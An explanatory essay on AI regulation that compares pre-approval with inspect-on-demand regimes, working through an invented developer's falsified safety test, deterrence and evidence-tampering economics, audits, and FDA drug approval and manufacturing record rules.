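# Approval before release or records kept for inspection: two ways to oversee AI

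## What pre-approval and inspect-on-demand regimes require

Pre-approval and inspect-on-demand are two ways for a government to oversee an activity that could cause harm. Under pre-approval, the activity is unlawful until an authority has examined evidence about it and given permission. The United States regulates new medicines and new types of aircraft this way. Under inspect-on-demand, a company may start without permission, but it must keep records of what it does and show them to officials who ask. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar distinction for AI between supervision, which penalises violations after they occur, and licensing, which is meant to prevent them.

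Four questions separate the two regimes.

| Question | Pre-approval | Inspect-on-demand |
|---|---|---|
| When must the evidence exist? | Before the activity starts | From the start of the activity until a fixed period has run out |
| Who holds it? | The authority, which receives a copy | The company |
| Who must act first? | The company, by applying | The authority, by asking |
| What follows if the authority does nothing? | The activity stays unlawful | The activity continues |

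A legislature can change, with a single clause, whether a company may go ahead when the regulator has not responded. American drug law has used both rules. According to *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, a history by the Food and Drug Administration, the agency that licenses medicines, an application under the 1938 law took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened, so a company that heard nothing could sell its drug on day 61. The 1962 amendments required an affirmative decision, within 180 days or however long the review needed, and a company that heard nothing had to keep waiting.

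Lawyers call the 1938 arrangement deemed or tacit approval. *Directive 2006/123/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) makes it the default for many service businesses in the European Union, although member states may depart from it for overriding reasons of public interest. The authority's deadline starts to run only when the applicant has submitted every document, and the authority may extend it once. The directive's preamble also mentions national rules that treat silence as a refusal. This differs from an open-ended wait because the applicant can challenge a refusal in court.

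### Frontier models and AI agents

Most proposals for pre-approval of AI concern frontier models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes foundation models as general-purpose systems that take large amounts of data and computing to build and can power many applications. Frontier models are the most capable of these. A regulator needs a more precise boundary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability tests, so its boundary moves with the field. Several American laws instead use a fixed threshold of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. A developer can estimate that figure before training begins, when the model's capabilities can't yet be tested.

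An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as calling tools, running code or sending messages. An agent that books a trip might search for flights, fill in a payment form and email the receipt. Tests before release can only sample the actions an agent might take. After release, an event log provides evidence of what the agent did. Software writes this time-ordered record automatically as the agent works.

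### One release under both regimes

Suppose an invented developer, Tamarack, wants to release a frontier model, Tamarack 5. One safety standard, on biological weapons, allows the model to give testers usable help in at most four of 200 attempts to extract instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen. The model gives usable help in 18, but an employee writes "3" in the test report.

Under pre-approval, Tamarack might have to deal with the regulator before the model exists. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a process adapted from American aircraft certification. Tamarack first applies for authorisation to train, submitting a description of the model, a timetable, a forecast of its capabilities and proof of agreed safety and security measures. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, including the pathogen test, and Tamarack plans an experiment to meet each one. After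 training, Tamarack runs the experiments and submits the results, say on 1 March. If the regulator finds that they meet every requirement, it issues a deployment card, which states the conditions of lawful release and the safety duties that continue afterwards.

How long Tamarack waits depends on the regulator's staff and on how difficult the evidence is to assess. *Certified Safe* puts the FDA's review time for a new drug at 6 to 10 months. If the review of Tamarack 5 took 6 months, the model would reach the public on 1 September at the earliest.

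The false result could be discovered at two points before that date. An official who watches the test sees 18 failures on the day. A reviewer who demands the 200 transcripts, or repeats the test, finds them during the months of review. But a reviewer who reads only the summary sees a figure of 3, which is within the limit of 4, and grants permission based on a false figure. Pre-approval gives reviewers a chance to check the result, but the law must still specify how thorough the check has to be.

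A model can also be used before it is approved. Tamarack's own staff could use it during the review, and *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned internal deployment among the main difficulties of its scheme. In drug regulation, the FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey refused to approve the sedative thalidomide for lack of evidence, but the FDA recounts that the American licensee had meanwhile distributed it to nearly 20,000 patients without the agency's knowledge. The agency later identified 17 cases of birth defects in the United States. Anderljung and colleagues cite internal use and theft before release as reasons to consider requiring licences for development as well as deployment.

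Under inspect-on-demand, Tamarack writes a safety plan, a test protocol and a risk assessment, and files the 200 transcripts and the false report in its own archive. It releases the same model on 1 March without waiting for approval. After the release, it adds event logs, incident reports and a note of every change to the model, and it must keep the whole file for, say, five years.

In May of the following year, an official asks for the pathogen test. If the official counts the transcripts, they will find the 18 failures, but the public will already have had the model for 14 months. If no official asks, the false figure can stay in the archive until the five years are up. Because Tamarack controls the file, it could delete the transcripts before the request arrives. The outcome would then depend largely on whether the law treats missing records as evidence against the company.

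Inspect-on-demand gives the official 14 months of evidence about real use, which no reviewer could have had before release. If the model had legitimately passed its test and users had then found a way around its safeguards, the logs and incident reports might show the problem, but the application file would not.

### Forms between the two

American states regulate insurance prices in ways that cover almost the whole range from pre-approval to inspect-on-demand. NAIC's *Rate Filing Methods for Property/Casualty Insurance, Workers’ Compensation, Title* (2025), a chart from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, defines the main ones. Under "prior approval", an insurer must file a new rate and wait for approval, though often the rate is approved automatically if the state doesn't respond by a deadline, which is 16 working days for some workers' compensation filings in Colorado.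 Under "file and use", the insurer must file before it charges the new rate but needs no approval, and the state may disapprove the rate later. Under "use and file", the insurer can charge the new rate first and file within a set period. Under "no file", the plain form of inspect-on-demand, the insurer files nothing but keeps the records behind its rates and shows them to the commissioner on request.

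Under both "file and use" and "use and file" rules, the company must send documents to the authority but does not need its permission. The authority then holds a dated copy that the company cannot quietly replace, though it does not necessarily read that copy. Missouri, for example, requires only an informational filing for commercial property and casualty insurance, which the state neither reviews nor approves.

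A single activity can also move from one regime to the other when it crosses a threshold. Alabama lets insurers file and use many commercial rates but requires prior approval for an overall increase of 10% or more. Wyoming requires prior approval of property and casualty rates in an uncompetitive market but no filing in a competitive one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a similar shift over time, in which developers would at first only notify the government of a planned frontier training run. As risks grew, they might have to submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually they might have to wait for approval.

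Under self-certification, a company checks its own product against the legal standard, signs a declaration that the product complies, and keeps the supporting file in case an official asks for it. Minnesota offers a version of this for car and home insurance, where a rate can take effect as soon as it is filed if an officer of the insurer certifies that it complies with the law. The signature adds no evidence about the product, but it identifies a person who has vouched for the file. In Tamarack's case, that would be whoever signed for the figure of 3.

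In an independent audit, a body outside both the company and the regulator examines the company's records and practices. It reports to the company, the authority or the public, depending on the rule. An audit checks a company that is already allowed to operate, but if the law forbids release without a favourable report, the audit works as pre-approval by a private body. An audit's reliability depends heavily on who picks and pays the auditor. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals from the developer of the Claude models, would require frontier developers to engage at least one independent evaluator. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the evaluator would be barred from having financial ties to the developer, and that a system for rating and assigning evaluators would keep companies from choosing the most lenient.

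Officials stationed inside a company can see records as staff create them, without requesting each document, so they may discover a false entry in days rather than months. They have no application to approve or reject, and their presence alone does not give them the power to block a release.

AI companies have offered a private version of this arrangement. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome outside evaluators working inside their companies. A letter backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton soon set conditions for such an arrangement, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Such an evaluator depends on the company for access, unlike an official with statutory powers. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) notes that the two companies choose their reviewers.

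### Keeping, publishing and giving access

A law can impose a duty to keep a record, to publish it, or to give an authority access to it, without imposing the other two. Debates about AI oversight often conflate these three duties.

If Tamarack only has to keep its test transcripts, they survive, but no outsider learns of the 18 failures. If it must publish a summary, the public can read the figure of 3, but no outsider can check it. If it must open the transcripts to officials, they can find the true number, though the public may never hear it. Bommasani and colleagues likewise treat publishing information and independently verifying safety claims as separate tasks, under the motto "trust but verify".

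The talks over evaluators inside AI companies have centered on this distinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed within days. In October Reuters, citing two people familiar with the discussions, reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. A third person said that the information a company most wants to protect can be the same information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

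Giving regulators access creates a security risk, since a regulator's archive of model details is a target for thieves. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that authorities collect only what they clearly need and limit access to it to a few staff. Inspecting the details on the company's premises avoids creating a second copy, but it leaves the company in control of the original.

### The two errors a regulator can make

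A regulator can approve something dangerous or block something safe. Writers on drug regulation describe these errors with terms from statistics. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* defines a type I error as approving a drug that lacks true efficacy or safety, and a type II error as failing to approve a drug that is effective or safe.

Making a given test harder to pass reduces the number of bad products approved but increases the number of good ones rejected. More evidence can reduce both errors, but it takes time to collect, and the delay also withholds good products. *The philosophy of pharmaceutical regulation* describes this as a choice between early access based on immature data and a later, better-informed decision.

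The two regimes distribute the errors differently. In an invented example, 10 of 100 models are dangerous. Officials detect 80% of the dangerous models they examine and wrongly judge 10% of the safe ones to be dangerous. Under pre-approval, officials examine all 100 models before release. Under inspect-on-demand, all 100 go into use and officials later examine 20 at random. The expected results are as follows.

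| | Pre-approval | Inspect-on-demand, after inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models in use | 2 | 8.4 |
| Safe models wrongly stopped | 9 | 1.8 |
| Safe models released late because of review | 81 | 0 |

The calculation assumes that developers behave the same way under both regimes. In practice, the prospect of a penalty may keep some dangerous models off the market, and inspectors who follow up complaints should find more problems than inspectors who choose at random.

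Errors are harder to count in real cases. *When Public Health Goes Wrong* reports an argument by the political scientists Daniel Carpenter and Michael Ting that a drug's withdrawal does not prove its approval was a mistake, because the approval process may have had no way to detect the harm. The count also depends on the standard used. A review after the 1962 amendments found about a third of the drugs approved since 1938 ineffective, but the 1938 law had required evidence only of safety. An authority can also err by failing to act, and under inspect-on-demand this error is easy to overlook, since an inspection that never took place leaves no decision to criticise.

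A wrong clearance does more harm when no one can undo it. The European Union's services directive therefore allows a member state to require prior authorisation only where a less restrictive measure would fail, in particular because later inspection "would take place too late to be genuinely effective". In Florida, a car insurer that charges an excessive rate before filing it must return the excess premium, so a late correction still repairs much of the loss. The release of a frontier model can be harder to reverse. When Meta announced LLaMa in February 2023, it gave approved researchers the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Within a week, as Anderljung and colleagues recount, users had posted them on several websites in breach of Meta's terms. A later order to withdraw the model would not have retrieved those copies.

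## How each regime deters, and when tampering pays

A regulator that cannot retrieve a model after its release may still deter the developer from releasing it, if the developer expects a penalty large enough to make the release unprofitable. Inspect-on-demand relies mainly on this expectation.

Economists usually analyse deterrence with a model Gary Becker first published in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources elsewhere. The threat they face depends on the probability of conviction and the size of the punishment.

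Under inspect-on-demand, the authorities need to do two things before they can punish anyone. They must inspect the company, which happens with probability p, and the inspection must uncover the violation, which happens with probability d. If F is the fine and g is what the company gains by breaking the rule, a company that cares only about expected profit will comply when

p × d × F > g

Suppose that Tamarack, the invented developer whose model failed its pathogen test, would gain $100 million more by releasing the model anyway than by fixing it first. Officials inspect one release in five, find the violation in 80% of inspections if the records are honest, and fine Tamarack $1 billion when they do. Tamarack's expected fine is 0.2 × 0.8 × $1 billion, or $160 million, which is more than the $100 million gain, so the release isn't worth it. These figures, like the later ones for Tamarack,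 are illustrative.

Mistaken fines weaken the threat. If inspectors also fined one in ten of the compliant companies they visited, Tamarack would expect to pay $20 million even if its model were safe. Breaking the rule would then add only $140 million to its expected fines.

The expected fine stays the same if the government inspects a tenth as often and multiplies the fine by ten. Inspectors cost money, but a fine only moves money from the company to the state. Becker therefore concluded that, if offenders are indifferent to risk, society loses least by catching very few and punishing those heavily. In Tamarack's case, that might mean inspecting one release in 50 and setting the fine at $10 billion. But Becker also cited studies of seven types of felony in which offenders usually responded more to a higher chance of conviction than to a harsher punishment. If companies behave the same way,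 rare inspections with huge fines would deter them less than the formula predicts.

### Fines that a company cannot pay

At Tamarack's rates of inspection and detection, a fine has to exceed $625 million (the gain of $100 million divided by 0.16) to deter the release. If everything Tamarack owns is worth $300 million, its expected loss is at most $48 million, however large the fine. A legislature creates the same problem if it caps the fine too low, and the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois all contain caps.

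Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares lawsuits after an accident with safety rules that apply beforehand. The choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. A company that owns $5 billion but could cause $50 billion of damage has little financial reason to worry about the last $45 billion, which favours safety rules. If the company understands the danger much better than the authority does, the case is stronger for letting it choose its own precautions and holding it liable for the result. In the working-paper version, Shavell (1983) argued that activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment should face direct constraints.

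Inspect-on-demand differs from liability because an official can act before anyone is harmed. But as with liability, a company may escape detection or lack the money to pay. Under pre-approval, an authority can take away the gain itself by refusing permission, which works even against a company with no money.

Lawsuits and prior rules can also work together. A company that can't predict what a court will later call negligent may take the wrong amount of care. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen argue in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* that a safety standard set in advance can correct this. Because liability still applies, the standard can be lower than it would need to be on its own. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) later added a mild premise that the argument needed. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* also supports combining the two when victims die or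 suffer serious injury, since money cannot fully compensate them. For frontier models, this reasoning would support a modest set of compulsory tests before release, with penalties and lawsuits if something goes wrong.

### When tampering pays

So far Tamarack has kept honest records. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, finds that when offenders can spend money to reduce the chance that the authorities catch and fine them, the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one.

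Suppose Tamarack replaces its 200 test transcripts with harmless inventions. The work costs k, and it lowers the chance that an inspection reveals the violation from d to d2. An inspector may also discover the tampering, with probability q, and this brings a separate fine, T. The expected cost of breaking the rule and tampering is

k + p(d2F + qT)

Let k be $5 million, d2 be 0.2, q be 0.3 and T be $200 million. The sum is then 5 + 0.2 × (0.2 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 200) = 57, in millions of dollars. The dangerous release is worth $100 million, so it now pays. The table shows what happens when the government changes one rule at a time.

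| Change (amounts in $ millions) | Expected cost with honest records | Expected cost with tampering | Does a violation worth 100 pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 160 | 57 | Yes |
| Main fine F doubled to 2,000 | 320 | 97 | Yes, just |
| Inspection rate p doubled to 0.4 | 320 | 109 | No |
| Tampering fine T raised to 1,500 | 160 | 135 | No |
| Adverse inference restores d2 to 0.8 | 160 | 177 | No |

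Doubling the main fine does little because a tamperer rarely pays it. The chance that officials inspect Tamarack and see through the false records is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so an extra $1 billion on the fine adds only $40 million to a tamperer's expected cost. The larger fine also makes tampering more valuable. Tamarack would save money by tampering if the work cost less than $108 million at the original fine, or less than $228 million at the doubled fine.

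As Sanchirico (2006) explains in *Detection Avoidance*, harsher penalties discourage violations, but they also encourage anyone who still commits one to spend more on hiding it. In the paper's example, cutting the chance of detection by one percentage point is worth $1,000 to an offender if the fine is $100,000, and $2,000 if the fine is $200,000.

Raising the fine for tampering to $1.5 billion deters Tamarack from breaking the rule because tampering and keeping true records would now both cost more than the release is worth. If it did break the rule, it would still forge the transcripts, since tampering would cost 135 and keeping true records would cost 160. Sanchirico (2004) makes this argument in *Evidence Tampering* about a manufacturer choosing between a safe and an unsafe design. A company for which tampering is only just worthwhile may stop when the penalty rises, but its total expected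 cost hardly changes, so it has little new reason to choose the safe design. The incentive is stronger for companies that would tamper anyway, because an unsafe design now has a higher expected cost for them.

A larger fine for tampering also gives Tamarack a reason to hide the tampering better. Suppose that spending another $10 million to alter its backups would cut the chance of discovery from 0.3 to 0.1. With a tampering fine of $200 million, this would raise its expected cost from $57 million to $59 million, so Tamarack wouldn't do it. With a fine of $1.5 billion, it would lower the expected cost from $135 million to $85 million, making the dangerous release profitable again.

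Sanchirico argues that this problem has no natural end, because a penalty for covering up a cover-up gives people a reason to hide that too. The law could in theory punish each further layer of cover-up more severely than the last, but investigators can rarely tell which layer they have found, and American sentencing guidelines suggest lighter punishments for the deeper ones.

*Detection Avoidance* therefore puts more weight on procedures that make tampering less effective. For example, prosecutors who offer deals to cooperating employees give them a reason to keep secret copies of incriminating documents, so the company gains less from shredding the originals. Filing duties have a similar effect, since the authority already has its own copy. Logs that reveal later alterations would raise q. Sanchirico warns that a government shouldn't simply make tampering more laborious, because some companies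 will respond by working harder at it. The government has to reduce the protection that each extra dollar spent on tampering buys.

American courts and prosecutors mostly punish the destruction of evidence when a particular case is under way or expected, and have done much less about companies that routinely discard documents years earlier. *Evidence Tampering* partly defends this pattern, because long before a dispute a manufacturer often can't tell which documents would hurt it, so it has less reason to destroy them selectively.

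That defence doesn't fit a safety test with a fixed limit. Tamarack knows on the day of the test that 18 failures are too many and that the transcripts prove it. A retention duty makes destroying the transcripts unlawful from the start, whether or not anyone is investigating.

Nobody has good estimates of how often companies tamper. In *Evidence Tampering*, Sanchirico found that experts were surprisingly unanimous that tampering was rampant, but that the data they cited were unreliable. A legislator using the formula would have to guess d2 and q.

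### Treating missing records as evidence

An adverse inference makes missing or refused records count against whoever should have produced them. In 1988, for example, an appeals court reviewed a jury instruction from a case against the gunmaker Remington. The instruction suggested that jurors could assume that documents the company held but had not handed over were unfavorable to it. Courts can go further, as when a Florida court shifted the burden of proof onto the bank Morgan Stanley because it had stonewalled requests for evidence. Federal judges may also treat disputed facts as proven or decide the whole case against the party at fault.

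The rule can apply to physical evidence too. Dropkin (2002) describes a lawsuit over a boat in which people on one side used a chain saw and a sledgehammer to destroy the part critical to their own theory. The defendants could no longer inspect that part and asked the court for a remedy, and the judge responded with an instruction to the jury.

In Tamarack's case, an adverse inference would restore the chance of the main fine after an inspection to 80%, as if the transcripts still existed. Tamarack would have spent $5 million destroying them for no gain. It would also risk the separate fine for tampering, which brings its expected cost to $177 million. Without that fine, the expected cost would be $165 million, only $5 million more than for an honest violator. As Sanchirico observes, an adverse inference seems to leave a violator that destroys evidence about as well off as if it had been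 honest. It removes the profit from tampering but adds almost no punishment for the attempt.

Deterrence depends heavily on what triggers the inference. The figure of 177 assumes that the inference applies whenever the transcripts are missing. Suppose instead that officials must first prove deliberate destruction, and succeed 30% of the time. After an inspection, the chance of the main fine would be 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 38%. Tamarack's expected cost would fall to 93, and the dangerous release would be profitable. A law can avoid this by listing the records that a company must keep. Officials would then need to show only that 200 transcripts were missing, without proving who deleted them or why.

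Forgery is harder to deal with than destruction, because a complete set of plausible transcripts leaves no gap. Officials can then draw the inference only if they discover the forgery, for instance by repeating the test or comparing the file with a copy held elsewhere.

The rule can also punish companies for bad luck. If Tamarack had a safe model but a 2% chance of losing its records through a server failure, a strict inference would cost it an expected $3.2 million, which gives it a reason to pay for reliable backups. But a compliant company whose backups also failed could face a $1 billion fine, so a fair rule would let it rebut the inference with other evidence.

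### Why a company would report itself

Some laws call for companies to report their own violations. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, identify two advantages. The authority doesn't have to detect violations that companies report, and those companies face a certain penalty rather than an uncertain one.

Suppose Tamarack has already released the dangerous model and kept honest records. It expects to pay $160 million, so it should be willing to report itself in exchange for a guaranteed fine of $150 million. The offer doesn't encourage violations, because $150 million is still more than the release was worth.

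If Tamarack can tamper at an expected cost of $57 million, it will ignore the offer of a $150 million fine for self-reporting. The regulator would have to lower that fine below $57 million to persuade it to report, but a developer could then release a dangerous model, confess, and still profit. With the strict adverse inference in place, Tamarack's cheapest alternative is again to keep honest records and wait, at $160 million, so it would accept the offer. Whether a duty to report incidents is effective therefore depends partly on how the law treats missing records, even though the two rules may be in different parts of the statute.

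### False evidence in an application

A company can also falsify the evidence it submits for approval. Pre-approval has one clear advantage here, because the authority examines every application, which raises p from 0.2 to 1. If reviewers were as thorough as the inspectors and the fines stayed the same, tampering would cost Tamarack an expected $265 million, not counting the loss from a refused release.

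But an authority that examines every release may examine each file less closely. Suppose reviewers read only summaries, and this cuts d2 to 0.02 and q to 0.03, a tenth of their former values. The expected cost of tampering then falls to $31 million, below the $57 million under inspect-on-demand, so in this example examining one release in five thoroughly deters forgery better than examining all of them quickly.

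### How large the harm must be to justify review

Even a thorough review may cost more than it is worth. Suppose 1% of proposed releases are dangerous. Suppose also that review before release stops 70% of them and costs $50 million per release, including the cost of delay, while the threat of later inspection stops 50% and costs $5 million per release.

Out of 100 releases, one would be dangerous on average. Review would cost $5 billion in total and leave an expected 0.3 dangerous releases. Inspection would cost $0.5 billion and leave 0.5. Review would therefore cost $4.5 billion more and prevent 0.2 more dangerous releases, so it is the better choice only if each dangerous release would do more than $22.5 billion of harm.

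All of these inputs are invented, and the threshold is sensitive to most of them.

| Changed assumption | Harm per dangerous release above which review is better |
|---|---|
| None | $22.5 billion |
| One release in 1,000 is dangerous | $225 billion |
| One release in 10 is dangerous | $2.25 billion |
| Longer delays raise the cost of review to $200 million per release | $97.5 billion |
| Tampering cuts the success of inspection to 20% | $9 billion |
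| False applications cut the success of review to 55% | $90 billion |

The share of dangerous releases has the greatest effect, and it is probably the hardest number to estimate for a new kind of model. The gap between the two success rates also matters. If false applications lowered review's success rate to 50%, review would stop no more dangerous releases than inspection does, so no amount of harm would justify its extra cost.

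A government can also use both review and inspection. Suppose review is already in place and the threat of inspection would stop half of the dangerous releases that get past it. Adding inspection would then be worthwhile if a dangerous release caused more than about $3.3 billion of harm. This assumes that inspectors look for problems the reviewers missed. If inspectors and reviewers relied on the same false summary, inspection would add much less.

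### Experiments with inspectors and auditors

California's workplace safety regulator inspected some workplaces at random, which let researchers measure the effect of inspections. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales or credit ratings.

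A later study, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), found that each random inspection in a federal programme led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, also a fall of 9%. The agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where they were likely to prevent the most.

These studies are good evidence that inspecting a workplace can improve safety there. They are weaker evidence of Becker's kind of deterrence, in which companies behave better because an inspector might come. Workplaces in the California comparison group also faced that threat, so comparing the two groups can't measure its effect.

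The results are also hard to apply to AI. Injuries are common enough to count across hundreds of workplaces, but a regulator of frontier models would oversee only a few developers and would hope never to see the worst outcomes. It could visit every developer each year, so it would have less need to choose between companies. It would still have to choose which tests, logs and internal deployments to examine, and the evidence on targeting suggests that this choice could matter as much as the number of visits.

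Doubling the inspection rate for a group of industrial plants raised compliance only slightly in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe working with the state's environmental regulator to assign the extra inspections at random. The full sample contained 960 plants, according to J-PAL's summary.

In an earlier version of the study, Duflo and colleagues reported that treatment plants were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards. But the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters, which bore most of the costs of regulation. In terms of Becker's model, the experiment raised p, but the expected penalty stayed small for most plants.

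The regulator visited half of the plants less than once a year, but it might visit those it expected to be the dirtiest ten times a year. Duflo and colleagues estimated from a model of the regulator's behaviour that the inspections it chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. But the regulator had poor information about pollution, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

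An AI regulator could face the same problem. If it measured its work by counting visits and citations, it might look effective while missing the most dangerous practices. A developer's event logs and incident reports could help it decide where to inspect, but the developer writes those records and could mislead the regulator about where to look by tampering with them.

Of the Gujarat experiments, the one on auditors has the closest parallel in AI. Industrial plants in the state chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. In a two-year field experiment, the researchers changed the audit market for some plants to give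 auditors an incentive to report accurately.

The auditors became more truthful, and the share of plants they falsely reported as compliant fell sharply. The plants then reduced their emissions, which matters most for deterrence because the legal limit had not changed. Honest reports had made it harder for a plant to pollute and still appear to comply.

AI developers that choose their own outside evaluators create a similar conflict of interest, which Anthropic's proposed system for rating and assigning evaluators is meant to address. The effect may not be the same size for AI as it was in Gujarat. A pollution reading can be checked by measuring the same chimney again, but an evaluator of a frontier model may need the developer's permission to repeat a test. Because there are only a few developers to work for, an evaluator may also worry about losing future access to one of them, even if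 someone else pays.

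## Drug manufacturing: approval of the product, inspection of the factory's records

The Gujarat regulator inspected plants that were already running. American drug law applies both regimes to the same product. A company may not sell a new medicine until the FDA has approved it. After that, the company doesn't need approval for each batch, but it must keep records of every batch and show them to inspectors.

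### Approving the drug

Before testing a new compound on people, a company sends the FDA its animal results, its trial plan and details of how it makes the compound. The trial may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. To sell the finished drug, however, the company needs the FDA's explicit approval. It has to submit the results of its trials, which usually progress from a small safety test to comparisons in hundreds or thousands of patients. It also submits the drug's composition, the proposed label, and a description of the factories, methods and controls it will use.

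FDA physicians, statisticians and chemists each review part of the application. The statisticians can rerun the company's analysis on data from individual patients, and inspectors can visit the hospitals that ran the trials to compare the submitted figures with the original charts. Inspectors may also visit the factory before approval to check whether it can make the drug at commercial scale and whether the data in the application match the original records there. So even approval depends partly on records the company keeps. The FDA can refuse a drug because its manufacturing is inadequate, even if the trials went well.

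In 1984, Congress created a shorter route to approval for generic copies of existing drugs. The manufacturer doesn't repeat the large trials. Instead, volunteers take the copy and the brand-name drug at different times, and researchers measure how much of the active ingredient reaches the blood and how high its concentration rises. For most drugs, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of copy to original must lie entirely between 80% and 125% on both measures. The manufacturer also runs stability tests, storing samples at a set temperature and humidity and testing them at intervals to find out how long the drug lasts.

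Approval covers the manufacturing process as well as the drug, so a company that wants to change the process may have to return to the FDA. How long it must wait depends on how much the change could affect quality.

| Activity | What the company sends the FDA | May it go ahead without permission? |
|---|---|---|
| Selling a new drug | Full application | No |
| Major change to the process | Supplement to the application | No |
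| Moderate change | Supplement, usually 30 days before shipping | Yes, unless the FDA objects in time |
| Minor change | A note in the next annual report | Yes |
| Making a routine batch | Nothing | Yes |

The last row has exceptions. For some vaccines, the FDA can block the release of each lot until the agency has cleared it. Manufacturers must also report to the FDA when something goes wrong. For example, if a batch already on sale fails its specifications, the company must alert the agency within three working days.

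### What the factory must write down

eCFR's *§ 211.188 Batch production and control records*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations, requires a record for every batch with complete information about its production and control. Staff enter the date of each significant step, the equipment, the weight of each ingredient and the names of the people who did the work and checked it. They also compare the actual yield with the theoretical one. If 100 kilograms of powder should make 200,000 tablets of 500 milligrams each and the packing line reports 230,000, somebody has to explain where the other tablets came from. The company's own quality unit must review the record before the batch leaves.

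Laboratory records must include all data and calculations from every required test, and the signature of a second person who checked them. A chemist can't run a test six times and file only the passing result. In 1993 a federal judge ruled against Barr Laboratories, a generic manufacturer, partly for retesting failed batches until they passed. A similar rule would have required Tamarack to keep all 200 of its test transcripts and have a second employee check and sign the count.

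Companies must also set aside samples of each batch, generally twice the amount needed for all the required tests. An inspector who doubts a result can have the drug tested again.

According to eCFR's *§ 211.180 General requirements*, manufacturers must keep batch records for at least one year after the batch expires, or for three years after distribution for certain non-prescription drugs that carry no expiry date. If tablets made in January 2026 expire in January 2028, the manufacturer could lawfully destroy their records in early 2029. Investigators who need the records after that would need their own copies.

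Since 1997 a separate set of rules, Part 11, has covered electronic records. A laboratory instrument may store thousands of test results that an analyst could delete or recalculate in seconds. The text in the eCFR therefore requires secure, computer-generated audit trails that log the date and time whenever an operator creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not obscure the earlier entry. The company has to keep the trail for as long as the record and let the FDA copy it.

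An audit trail covers only what happens inside the system, so it misses tests run on an unregistered machine. It is also of little use if staff share a password or can switch the trail off. According to the trade publication BioPharma Dive, the FDA's drug centre sent 12 warning letters about manufacturing in 2015 to 11 companies with plants in India. At least nine of the plants lacked adequate controls against the manipulation of electronic data.

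In its guidance on the scope of Part 11, the FDA acknowledged manufacturers' complaints that some readings of the rule would raise costs and discourage new technology without much benefit to health. In 2003 the agency said it would not normally enforce some of the audit-trail and retention provisions on their own, though companies still had to meet the underlying manufacturing rules.

### How officials get to see it

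Section 704 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (*§ 374. Inspection* in GovInfo's United States Code) lets FDA officials enter a drug factory at reasonable times. In a plant that makes prescription drugs, they may examine records, files, processes and controls, but not most financial and pricing data. Companies have tried to apply these exceptions too broadly. In a 2022 answer to industry questions, the FDA said that a firm may not withhold manufacturing records because it filed them with personnel documents or because its lawyers produced them, but may redact information the agency has no authority to inspect.

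FDA officials can get the records without visiting the factory. A later paragraph of section 704 requires a manufacturer to send them on request, at its own expense, before an inspection or in place of one, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the law as of October 2025. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) reports that 8 of the 13 warning letters the FDA sent to Chinese drug plants in fiscal year 2024 resulted from such requests.

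Requesting records remotely takes little effort, but it lets officials check only the records. Eban (2019), a journalist who investigated the generic drug industry for a decade, reports that inspectors at one Indian plant found perfect paperwork for air, water and surface tests that the laboratory was not doing, on samples that did not exist. An official reading the same paperwork in Maryland would have had no reason to doubt it.

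In July 2012 Congress passed a law that gave drug manufacturers a strong reason to let inspectors in. Under section 707, drugs are treated as adulterated if the owner or operator of the factory where they were made delays, denies or limits an inspection, or refuses to permit one (FDA, *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device*, 2024). Selling an adulterated drug in the United States is illegal.

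This goes further than an adverse inference, because the tablets can be illegal to sell even if they are pure. The FDA must show only that the company obstructed the inspection, and the company can defend itself by giving a reasonable explanation for what it did.

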